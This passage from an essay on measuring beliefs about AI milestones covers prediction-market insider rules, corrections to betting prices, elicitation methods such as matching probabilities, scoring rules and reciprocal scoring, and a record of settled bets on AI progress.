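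In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using internal search data to bet on which celebrities would top the company's annual list of popular searches. They allege that he made about $1.2 million, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026). Google called such betting "a serious breach of our policies", according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets in the United States, filed a civil complaint the same day. In February it had issued an advisory affirming its power to pursue people who trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to the information's source, as described in Cleary Gottlieb's *Betting on Company Information*. By November, Apple had restricted such betting by staff and contractors, according to AppleInsider's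 *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

Companies differ in which bets they forbid employees to make. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* (2026) contrasts OpenAI, which bars only trades that use inside knowledge, with the gunmaker Smith & Wesson, which bars any position connected to the company. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine recommends that companies stop staff from betting on any outcome tied to their employer. Intelligize also notes that Anthropic's plan to make employees sell shares on preset schedules would not stop an employee from betting on the date of a model release.

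Even OpenAI's narrower rule makes its researchers' probabilities hard to infer from their bets. Suppose a researcher would give a milestone a 40% chance on public evidence, but has seen an internal result that raises her estimate to 70%. If she buys at 0.60, she is using the result. If she keeps to the rule and bets as though she had never seen it, she stops buying at 0.40, and the observer records a probability she no longer holds. Most researchers could not work out that number anyway, because they cannot tell what they would have thought without the things they learned at work.

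The risk of breaking a rule by accident also enters v. If an employee thinks a bet carries a 1% chance of dismissal, and dismissal would cost her $1 million, v is −$10,000. She would then refuse any bet with a payout of $10,000 or less, whatever the price. With a payout of $100,000, the risk lowers the most she will pay by 10 points, and risk aversion also matters at that size.

Since June 2026, the prediction market Kalshi has required traders to disclose their employer in markets that it considers open to insider trading, and the answer can disqualify them (Quartz, 2026). Kalshi gave the example of a Google employee who wanted to trade on a Google market. Kalshi doesn't plan to check the answers routinely.

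An observer who wants betting prices must therefore rely on academics, independent forecasters, former employees, and company staff betting on milestones far from their own work. These people know less about what the leading laboratories are about to do. But if the rules keep insiders away, the remaining bettors have less reason to fear that the other bettor knows the answer, so their no-bet range narrows.

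### Putting the distortions together

One formula can combine the wait, the value of money after the milestone and the other motives. Take a buyer who pays at the start:

1. She hands over qS dollars and gets v dollars' worth of satisfaction at once, so the bet costs her qS − v now. By the settlement date that sum would have grown to R(qS − v), whether or not the milestone arrives.
2. A dollar is worth m to her if the milestone arrives and 1 if it does not. On average a dollar she is sure to have is worth pm + (1 − p).
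3. In return for giving up R(qS − v) sure dollars, she gets S dollars worth m each, with probability p. She breaks even when pmS = R(qS − v)(pm + 1 − p).

Dividing both sides by S, and writing π for R(q − v/S), gives π = pm / (pm + 1 − p). Solving for the credence gives

p = π / (π + m(1 − π)), where π = R(q − v/S).

The number π is what an observer would infer after correcting for the wait and the extra motives, but still assuming that a dollar is worth the same in both outcomes. When R = 1, v = 0 and m = 1, the formula reduces to p = q.

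Suppose three researchers each stop buying a four-year contract when its price reaches 0.30, and each could earn 5% a year elsewhere, so R is 1.22. The first is a campaigner whose wealth doesn't depend on the milestone and who values the publicity at 15 cents per dollar of payout. The second owns some shares in an AI company and would mildly like to be seen betting. The third has a fortune in such shares and bets only for money.

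| | m | v/S | Simple reading | Credence | Credence if λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | 1 | 0.15 | 30% | 18% | 25% |
| Part shareholder | 0.5 | 0.05 | 30% | 47% | 57% |
| Large shareholder | 0.2 | 0 | 30% | 74% | 81% |

The last column adds loss aversion. If the buyer measures gains and losses against what she would have had without the bet, this means replacing m with m/λ. The table omits risk aversion because it barely matters at payouts of about a thousand dollars.

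If both parties only promise to pay, they no longer forgo interest on their stakes, but the publicity still comes years before the payout. Then π = q − Rv/S, and the three credences without loss aversion fall to 12%, 39% and 68%. Either way, three people who behave identically can believe that the milestone is very unlikely, about as likely as not, or probable.

### Which inputs an observer can measure

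The price, the payout and the length of the wait are in the terms of the bet, and the formula's other three inputs are properties of the bettor. If the observer knows only that the buyer accepted the bet, and not the highest price she would have paid, the formula gives a lower limit for her credence. The table varies each of the bettor's three properties for the part shareholder, keeping the other inputs fixed.

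| Input | Varied from | To | Credence moves from | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly return elsewhere | 0% | 10% | 40% | 54% |
| v/S | 0 | 0.10 | 53% | 39% |
| m | 0.25 | 1 | 64% | 30% |

The return the bettor could get on her money elsewhere is the easiest to estimate. An observer can ask where she keeps her savings and whether she has debts, and the estimate will rarely be off by more than a few percentage points a year.

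An observer can estimate v by asking for the buyer's limit at two payouts. If she pays up to 0.50 when the payout is $1,000 and up to 0.32 when it is $10,000, then

v = (0.50 − 0.32) / (1/1,000 − 1/10,000) = $200.

Subtracting v/S from either price leaves 0.30, which is π/R. The calculation works whatever R and m are, because neither changes with the payout. It measures the motive net of any time spent agreeing terms. Risk aversion also lowers the limit as the payout grows, but only by about half a point between these two payouts for a buyer with $200,000 and logarithmic utility.

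This fails if the motive grows with the stake, as Colbourn thought it did. If publicity is worth 15% of the payout at every size, the buyer's limit is 15 points too high at both $1,000 and $10,000, and the observer will conclude that v is zero. Offering the same contract once in public and once in private is a better test. If she pays up to 0.45 in public and 0.38 in private on a $1,000 payout, being seen is worth $70 to her. Privacy removes the wish to impress and the fear of embarrassment, but her employer's rules and her enjoyment or dislike of gambling can still affect her limit.

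The value of m has the largest effect in the table and is the hardest to estimate, because ordinary bets cannot reveal it and the bettor may not know what her own shares and prospects are worth.

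## Elicitation methods that do not assume risk neutrality

An experimenter can design the question to prevent some of the distortions in a researcher's price, instead of estimating them afterwards. One way is to measure the bet in chances of winning a fixed prize rather than in dollars.

### Matching probabilities

Take the researcher whose credence in the household robot is 0.40. An experimenter offers her two options, both payable on 31 January 2031:

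- Option A pays $500 if the robot arrives by the end of 2030.
- Option B pays $500 with a chance of x, which a random number generator settles on the payment date.

She prefers A when x is 5% and B when x is 95%. At some value of x in between, she likes the two equally, and economists call that value her matching probability. Healy's *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture notes updated in 2026, defines having a belief of p as being indifferent between the two options when x equals p.

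The experimenter can find this point with a list of 100 rows. Option A is the same in every row, while the chance in Option B rises from 1% to 100%. The researcher says where she would switch from A to B, a computer picks one row at random, and she gets the option she chose in that row. If her credence is 0.40 but she chooses A through row 50, she has a 40% chance of the prize in rows 41 to 50, where B would have given her 41% to 50%. Switching too early also lowers her chance of the prize in some rows. Experimenters call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, after the three people who proposed a similar method in 1964.

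To see what the method removes, let a be the utility the $500 adds if the robot arrives, b the utility it adds if the robot does not, and D the factor by which she discounts anything she receives in 2031.

1. Option A is worth D × p × a to her.
2. Option B can pay whether or not the robot arrives, so it is worth D × x × (pa + (1 − p)b).
3. She is indifferent when the two are equal. D cancels, and dividing by b leaves

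x = pm / (pm + 1 − p), where m = a/b.

If money is worth the same to her in both outcomes, m is 1 and x equals p, however quickly the value of an extra dollar falls. With a credence of 0.50, the buyer with logarithmic utility and $200,000 would pay at most $0.438 per dollar of payout for a contract that pays $100,000, but her matching probability would be 0.50 for a prize of any size. Loss aversion has little effect because she puts up no money, and she has no opponent who might know more than she does.

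The effect of the wait cancels out only if both options pay on the same date. Suppose Option B paid at once and the researcher could earn 5% a year elsewhere. With a credence of 0.50 and a four-year wait, she would switch at about 0.41, the price she would have paid for the contract.

The value of money after the milestone does not cancel, so it shifts the matching probability by the same amount as it shifts the price of a small contract. The shareholder with a credence of 0.50 and an m of 0.2 still gives a matching probability of 0.17.

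Motives other than money can also bias these methods. People tend to prefer a bet on their own ability to a lottery with the same chance of winning, because they like to be in control. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control* estimates that this preference led participants in a matching task to report beliefs about themselves 18% higher than their true ones. If the same held for an engineer asked about her own team's robot, she would report a credence of 0.40 as 0.47. The effect should be weaker for another company's robot.

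### When the researcher has no single number

Matching probabilities are defined for a researcher who has one credence, but she may think that anything from 0.20 to 0.40 is reasonable. Option B has a known chance and Option A does not. Many people dislike unknown chances, which economists call ambiguity aversion and distinguish from risk aversion.

Suppose she judges every bet by its worst case. She treats a prize paid if the robot arrives as a 20% chance of winning, so she switches at 0.20. If the experimenter instead pays the prize if the robot doesn't arrive, the worst case is a 40% chance that it does, so she switches at 0.60. Her two answers add up to 0.80. Someone with a single credence would give answers that add up to 1, even if money were worth more to her in one outcome, because her second answer would be (1 − p) / (pm + 1 − p). Asking both questions therefore tests for ambiguity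 aversion but not for m.

*Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets* (Schmidt, 2019) proposes a test that distinguishes a single credence from a range of probabilities. The participant divides lottery tickets between an event and its opposite at several odds. Someone with a single credence puts every ticket on one side, except at the odds that match that credence. Someone who splits her tickets at two or more odds has a range of probabilities, and the odds at which she splits show where the range lies. In a small laboratory experiment, participants treated movements of the German stock exchange as almost as ambiguous as draws from an urn with an unknown mix of colours. AI milestones are probably at least as ambiguous, so a single matching probability is likely to understate what a cautious researcher believes.

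### The quadratic scoring rule

The quadratic scoring rule, which Armantier and Treich used in Ouagadougou, goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950. A person who reports probability r earns 1 − (1 − r)² of the largest payment if the event happens and 1 − r² of it if it does not. A risk-neutral person with credence p maximizes the expected payment when p(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, which gives the honest report r = p.

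For a person with utility u, each side of that condition also has to include what an extra dollar is worth at the payment she would receive:

r / (1 − r) = p / (1 − p) × u′(payment if it happens) / u′(payment if it does not).

When r is above 0.5, the payment is larger if the event happens, so an extra dollar is worth less in that case. The last factor is then below 1, which lowers the report. When r is below 0.5, the factor is above 1, which raises the report. Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.80 and logarithmic utility, and judges the payment without considering the rest of her wealth. She reports 0.695, which pays her 0.91 if the event happens and 0.52 if it does not. An honest report would have paid her 0.96 if the event happened and 0.36 if it did not.

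Healy lists three remedies from the statistician Leonard Savage's work or later work on scoring rules: paying very small sums, paying in chances of a prize, or measuring the person's attitude to risk and correcting for it. Holt and Laury's results give reason to doubt that paying small sums works.

### Paying in chances of a prize

The binarized scoring rule, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published in 2013, uses the quadratic scoring formula to set a person's chance of winning a fixed prize instead of a sum of money. Because the only outcomes are the prize or nothing, the expected utility of a chance s is u(nothing) + s × [u(prize) − u(nothing)], which rises linearly with s whatever the shape of u. A person who follows expected utility should therefore maximize her overall chance of winning, which she does by reporting her probability p honestly. But if the prize is worth m times as much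 to her when the event happens, she should report pm / (pm + 1 − p), as with a matching probability.

The table gives the chances for a person who is asked about an event and believes it is 80% likely.

| Report | Chance of the prize if it happens | Chance if it does not | Overall chance at a credence of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
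| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A researcher who reports 0.70 instead of her true 0.80 lowers her overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents if the prize is $8. But her chance of winning if the event does not happen rises from 36% to 51%. The temptation to misreport is greater for unlikely events. Someone who thinks an AI milestone has a 1% chance and reports 11% also lowers her overall chance of winning by only one point, but raises her chance of winning if the milestone arrives from 2% to 21%.

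Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report honestly under this rule. Undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh learned the chance that a random draw would select a red urn rather than a blue one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and then had to report that chance. Danz and colleagues counted any other answer as a false report. The students did this ten times for a prize of $8, and the instructions told every group that an accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. The groups differed only in the information they received about the payments. Each had 60 students, except the one with a calculator, which had 59.

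| What the students saw | False reports, all chances | Chance was 50% | Chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winning chances for every possible report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No figures on the payments | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| Winning chances only after each round, rounds 1–2 | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| Winning chances only after each round, rounds 9–10 | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% |
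| A verbal description of the payment rule | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |

Students who saw the figures gave false reports twice as often as students who saw none, even though the experimenters had just told them the correct number. Their false reports missed by an average of 17 percentage points, and more of them moved towards 50% than towards the nearer end of the scale. The false reports of students who saw no figures showed no pull towards the middle. The group that learned its winning chances one round at a time reported like the uninformed students at first and much like the informed ones by the end, so the figures seem to have caused the change.

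Risk aversion did not predict who misreported. One student explained that leaving every guess at 50% gave a 75% chance of winning the money whichever urn came up. Danz and colleagues attribute roughly 38% of the false reports to the task itself, 25% to a failure to combine the two chances into one, and the rest to some other feature of the payments. They also removed the question about beliefs and asked 162 people to choose between the pairs of chances in the table, given a 20% or 30% chance that the first of each pair would count. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance.

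Danz and colleagues also have some evidence that payments don't help even when people have to work out the answer, rather than repeat a number they have just read. After the students had seen balls drawn from the selected urn and had to update their estimate, 33% of the informed group's reports were more than 15 points from the correct answer, against 25% to 28% in most other groups.

The rule can also hide real differences between people. In a separate experiment, students competed at adding numbers and then estimated their chances of coming first in a group of four. Among students who saw no payment figures, men put their chance 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. The gap was only 4 points, and not statistically significant, among students who saw the figures, because the men's reports were closer to the middle. A survey that paid AI researchers this way might make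 those with short and long timelines look more alike than they are.

The quadratic rule did no better when Danz and colleagues tried it online. The rate of false reports was 39.2% among people who saw the payments and 25.6% among those who did not. In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the data from the original laboratory sessions and confirmed that reports were pulled towards the middle. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed many such experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

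An experimenter could hide the table of payments, but AI researchers can quickly derive it from the formula, and few would trust a payment rule that nobody would explain. The calculator is a better option for these researchers. People who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning misreported less only in the group that had the calculator.

The choice list is easier to reason about than the binarized rule because a participant only has to compare two ways of winning the same prize, one row at a time, instead of multiplying her credence by the chances on offer. Healy, in *Explaining the BDM*, notes that such lists work as long as people never choose an option that is plainly worse. However, the list has weaker incentives, since misreporting by ten percentage points lowers the chance of winning by half a percentage point, half as much as under the binarized rule.

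### Do the payments help at all?

*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the binarized rule and the matching mechanism with simply asking for a probability and paying nothing for accuracy. As in Pittsburgh, the experimenters supplied the chances, so they could measure the errors. Both paid methods took people more time and effort. The binarized rule led to larger errors than simply asking did, and the matching mechanism led to somewhat larger ones. An earlier online comparison, Burdea and Woon's *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, found no difference in average accuracy between the paid methods and a flat fee when the experimenters supplied the chances.

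In 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people who were good with numbers made smaller errors under the matching mechanism but not under the binarized rule. Participants who found the matching mechanism hard often put in more effort and became more accurate, which did not happen with the binarized rule. This favours the matching mechanism for AI researchers, who are better with numbers than the average online participant. Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, compared a version of the mechanism in which participants state a number with a "clock" version, in which the lottery's chance changes step by step until they stop it. The clock gave more accurate beliefs when enough participants did not understand the mechanism.

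Payments were unlikely to improve answers in these experiments, because participants had little to gain by thinking harder and no reason to exaggerate. A researcher with a public position on AI timelines may have a reason to exaggerate. In *Belief elicitation*, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) studied beliefs about another player's choice in a simple game, which participants had to form for themselves. Unpaid answers were as accurate as those from five paid methods, but paid answers better predicted what participants then did. Payment may have made people report what they really believed, or caution about money may have affected both their reports and their moves in the game.

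### Correcting for measured risk attitudes

An experimenter can measure how risk aversion distorts a participant's reports and correct for it. Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed in 2009 to begin with events whose chances everyone knows, such as rolls of dice. The experimenter records what the participant reports for each known chance, fits a curve to the results, and uses it to convert the participant's report for the event of interest into a corrected probability. If a researcher reports 65% for a roll with a 70% chance and then reports 65% for the robot, her corrected credence is 70%. The experimenter does not need to know why her reports differ from the known chances.

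Correcting reports with a curve measured on dice magnifies small inconsistencies. In Armantier and Treich's tenfold payment group, reports rose by only about 3 points for every 10 points of true chance near the middle of the scale, so a 3-point slip in a report would have moved the corrected credence by about 10 points. The correction also assumes that people report probabilities for AI milestones the same way they do for dice. A researcher who dislikes unclear odds will report the two differently, and the curve will not capture the difference.

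Steffen Andersen and colleagues took another route in 2014. They had participants choose between lotteries with known chances as well as report beliefs, and estimated each group's attitude to risk and its beliefs together. The formula for the quadratic rule shows how much depends on the estimate. For a report of 0.695 by someone who judges the payment in isolation, the implied credence is:

| Relative risk aversion g | Implied credence |
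|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.88 |

Estimates of g often vary this much between measurement methods. Healy warns in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* that risk aversion varies with the stakes and the setting, and that a measurement in one context often gives almost no information about behaviour in another.

The results so far are mixed. Trautmann and van de Kuilen found that correcting for risk aversion made scoring-rule reports more coherent: the probabilities people gave to an event and its opposite came closer to adding up to 1. But Danz and colleagues tried and failed to recover the uninformed students' beliefs about their rank from the informed students' reports. Once many people have reported 50% to be safe, their original beliefs can't be recovered from the data. Neither correction accounts for m, because dice and lotteries are not linked to the milestone.

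### Payment before the milestone resolves

All of these methods pay after the deadline, depending on whether the milestone arrived. Reciprocal scoring instead pays forecasters within weeks for predicting one another's answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with good forecasting records into two groups that cannot communicate. Each person forecasts the event, and earns more the closer the forecast is to the other group's median. Because the payment comes early and does not depend on the milestone, neither m nor the wait affects the answer, even for someone who thinks money will be worthless after the milestone.

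A forecaster who expects the other group to study the question carefully has an indirect reason to report honestly, because her own careful answer is her best guess about theirs. Low effort is also stable, because nobody gains by doing more if everyone expects everyone else to enter the first figure from a web search. Karger and colleagues argue that one forecaster whom the others know to be diligent is enough to break this pattern, if the prize is worth the effort and everyone expects diligent people to reach the same answer.

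They tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 online participants and 17 "superforecasters", people with excellent records from earlier tournaments. Everyone forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win $100 for accuracy against the real outcome, and another for closeness to the superforecasters' answers. A control group knew the $100 prizes would be awarded at random. The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average (lower is better). The control group's own median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raised its average.

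| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for accuracy against the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Paying people to match the superforecasters worked as well as paying them for accuracy on central forecasts, and slightly worse on the full range. Both methods beat the control group. But the questions were about the next few weeks, and much of the relevant information was public, so forecasters had good reason to think that careful people would agree. They would have much less reason to think so about AI milestones years away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless propose the method for long-range questions in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, because forecasts on those questions can't be scored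 against outcomes for a long time.

The main weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it discourages forecasters from correcting an error they all share. Suppose that both groups give the robot 60% because they have all seen the same impressive demonstration video. Their forecasts match, so they collect their prizes. One researcher then notices that a remote operator was controlling the robot, and her own estimate falls to 30%. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster reports an average of her own estimate and the answer she expects from others, weighted by how much she cares about the truth and about the prize. If the prize has three times the weight of the truth, she reports (30% + 3 × 60%) / 4, or 52.5%. If it has nine times the weight, she reports 57%, so a larger prize makes her conceal more of what she has found out.

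Karger and colleagues conclude the opposite, that larger prizes improve accuracy, because their model assumes that each forecaster's information is unbiased and independent of the others'. To deal with expected bias, they propose recruiting only forecasters with strong records, so that nobody has reason to expect the other group to err. Few people have such a record on AI milestones that take years to settle. For private information, they recommend large teams whose members talk freely with each other. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%, so a forecaster who knows the fact can safely use it. Large teams do not help with a confidential result from inside an AI company, which no one on the other team is likely to find.

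### A protocol for the robot milestone

An experimenter who wanted to know what researchers believe about the household robot could combine these methods so that each one checks another:

1. Write the terms of settlement, name a judge, and set 31 January 2031 as the payment date for every prize that depends on the robot.
2. Before mentioning any payment, ask each researcher in private for her probability.
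3. Explain the 100-row list in the instructions, and then ask only for the chance at which she would switch. Healy recommends this, with software that fills in the rows from the number she types.
4. Have her practise on dice with known chances, such as 10% and 70%. If she types a different number, go through the list with her again.
5. Ask for her switching chance when $500 is payable if the robot arrives, and again when it is payable if the robot does not. Choose one question and one row at random to count.
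6. Ask roughly how much richer or poorer the robot's arrival would make her.
7. Ask her to predict the median answer that a separate group of researchers gave in step 2, and pay a small prize for closeness within a month.

A researcher might give a probability of 0.45 in private but switch at 0.17 and 0.83. The two switching points add up to 1, so ambiguity does not explain the gap between them and her private answer. An m of 0.25 would explain it. If she has logarithmic utility and says in step 6 that she would be about four times richer, her private answer is credible. If she says her wealth would not change, either her private answer is exaggerated or money matters to her in some way she has not mentioned.

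Another researcher might say 0.40 and switch at 0.30 and 0.50. The two switch points add up to only 0.80, which suggests that she has a range from 0.30 to 0.50 in mind and judges each bet by its worst case. The prediction in step 7 shows whether she knows that her view is unusual. If she gives 0.45 and expects a median of 0.15, an experimenter can ask what she thinks the others have missed. Paying for the prediction separately leaves her free to disagree with the others in step 2.

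If a researcher's credence is 0.40 and that credence is correct, the $500 prize would cost the experimenter about $315 on average. The researcher would lose only $2.50 on average by misreporting her credence by ten points, so the incentive to be honest is small and wouldn't pay for hours of research. For an unlikely milestone the incentive nearly vanishes, since reporting 3% instead of 1% costs her 10 cents on average. A list that runs from 0.1% to 10% in steps of a tenth of a point raises that loss to about $1.

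The table shows which distortions each method removes, with the price of a contract for comparison.

| Method | Risk aversion | Loss aversion | Wait | Value of money after the milestone | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a contract | no | no | no | no | all of the distortions together |
| Matching probability | yes | yes | yes, if both options pay on one date | no | dislike of unclear odds |
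| Quadratic rule | no | partly | yes | no | reports drift towards 50% |
| Quadratic rule with correction | if the estimate is right | partly | yes | no | magnifies small inconsistencies |
| Binarized rule | in theory | in theory | yes | no | reports drift towards 50% once people see the payments |
| Reciprocal scoring | mostly | mostly | yes | yes | errors that all forecasters share |
| Unpaid question | yes | yes | yes | yes | no reward for care or honesty |

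## How accurate bets, surveys and markets have been on AI milestones

The protocol for the household robot would measure what a researcher believes, but we need outcomes to judge whether her beliefs are accurate. Many of the dates that people argued about in 2022 have now passed, so some forecasts can be checked. The record is still small, and much of it comes from a few people who like to bet.

### How many outcomes a test needs

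Take a forecaster whose 70% forecasts really do come true 70% of the time. Over n settled forecasts, the share that come true will differ from 70% by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / n).

If a forecaster's 70% forecasts are independent and come true 70% of the time on average, the share that come true has a standard error of about 14 percentage points for ten forecasts and about 5 for a hundred. Between five and nine of the ten will come true 92% of the time. But someone whose 70% forecasts come true only half the time will also see between five and nine come true 62% of the time, so ten outcomes are barely enough to distinguish the two forecasters.

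The formula assumes that the outcomes are independent. If every pair has correlation ρ, n forecasts carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, a hundred forecasts are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the standard error rises to 15 points. AI milestones may well be more correlated than that, since one good new model can pass several benchmarks in a week.

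Two people who forecast the same event are easier to compare. The outcome favours whoever gave it the higher probability, by the ratio of the two probabilities.

### Bets with a known result

One of the best-known forecasts was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils. In early 2022, Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their probabilities that an AI would be able to win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave 8% and took Yudkowsky's figure to be 16%.

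Yudkowsky and Christiano staked their credibility with readers. If an AI reached the milestone, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit, and a reader who had trusted the two men equally would now give him twice Christiano's weight. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit, and the same reader would give him about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight. Money would move between two bettors in the same proportions if both followed the Kelly rule. One reader thought the shift far too large, since neither man had studied the question for long, and Christiano agreed that it was unreasonable as advice.

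In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five of the six Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Readers of Christiano's post disagreed about whether this met the exact terms, but 16% was clearly the better forecast. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, treats the medals as weak evidence of new ability. By its account the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder. Christiano had expected that a lucky set of problems in any of four years could produce a gold, and he gave only 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, as quoted in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

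In *AI Bet!*, Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett $500 at even odds that no AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. ChatGPT had got a D on his labour economics midterm. Barnett paid his $500 in advance. If he would receive $1,000 for winning and could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, he needed a credence of about 67% to break even, because his $500 would have grown to about $670 by the deadline.

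Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A and equal to the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would not have been surprised by a C that year and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of six exams had an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of the five or more Barnett needed would be 7/64, or 11%. After seeing the result, Caplan gave himself only a 10–15% chance of winning, so his probability that Barnett would win had risen from about 11% to at least 85%. He then reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 got the top mark on an exam for a new course with no earlier papers to learn from. He did not concede in March 2023, partly because inflation was eroding what he would have to repay. Barnett wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan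 had won all 24 of his earlier bets.

In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, who later cofounded the AI company Mechanize. Litt would pay $750 if by 2030 an AI could write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Otherwise Besiroglu would pay $250. Litt would judge the outcome. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*, adds that the AI could spend up to $100,000 on computing per paper. At these stakes, Litt would expect to lose money unless he thought there was at least a 75% chance that AI would not reach this level by 2030.

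Within a year, Litt wrote that he expected to lose his bet, in a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in August 2026, days after OpenAI announced new results on ten open problems. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he told the interviewer that the event he bet against had not strictly happened but that he expected it very soon. He had also wrongly assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. In November, Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable proof (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

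In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that an image model would follow complex instructions by June 2025. The test allowed ten attempts at each of five prompts, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut, and Alexander needed a fully correct picture for at least three prompts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he declared victory after three months, but a team of professional image labellers passed only one prompt. The same team passed two in January 2024. A model passed all five in June 2025, and the agreed judge ruled for Alexander. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won on the specific terms but denies that this means AI has mastered how wholes are built from parts, which the two sides had been arguing about.

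The table adds the bets from earlier sections. The third column gives the price of the event, or the stated credences for the IMO.

| Bet | Event | Chance of the event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2022 | AI able to win IMO gold by 2025 | 8% and 16% | happened in July 2025 |
| Alexander and Vitor, 2022 | three of five pictures correct by June 2025 | 50% | happened |
| Barnett and Besiroglu with Tomás B., 2022 | two of seven milestones by 2026 | 50% | conceded in 2023 |
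| Barnett and Besiroglu with Helm-Burger, 2022 | two of seven milestones by 2030 | 75% | conceded in 2023 |
| Caplan and Barnett, 2023 | A on five of six exams by 2029 | 50% | unsettled; Caplan expects to lose |
| Litt and Besiroglu, 2025 | *Annals*-quality papers by 2030 | 25% | conceded in August 2026 |
| Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025 | collapse in AI revenue by end of 2026 | 16.7% | can no longer happen |

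### What the bets cannot show

The side that expected more from AI is ahead in all seven bets. If the prices were the true probabilities and the events were independent, the chance of this result would be about 3 in 1,000. That calculation uses 12% for the IMO and leaves out the 2030 milestones, which the 2026 ones would settle automatically. But the events were far from independent, because the rapid improvement in language models after 2022 helped to decide nearly all of them. The seven bets may therefore provide only as much evidence as one or two independent ones.

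Someone who bets that a milestone will arrive by 2030 can win on any day before then, while someone who bets against it must usually wait for the deadline. A list of settled bets drawn up in 2026 therefore contains too many wins by people who bet on fast progress, even if the odds were fair. Alexander's bet shows how much the deadline matters, because he would have lost if it had been January 2024.

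Bets on catastrophe are biased in the opposite direction. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes Caplan paying Greg Colbourn $250, which Colbourn must repay as $500 plus inflation if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Only a win for Caplan can ever be recorded, whatever the true probability was.

The bettors are also an unusual sample. Most are forecasters, bloggers, economists or campaigners, and only Litt bet on his own research field. Barnett or Besiroglu took part in four of the seven bets. They bet against fast progress in April 2022, but Barnett bet on fast progress against Caplan nine months later, and Besiroglu did the same against Litt in 2025. A person's side in a bet depends on the price and the milestone, so the table is not a way to rank the bettors by how accurate their general views of AI were.

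### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach many more researchers than bets do, and they avoid most of the distortions that affect prices. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, who had all published at leading AI conferences and had nothing to gain or lose from their forecasts.

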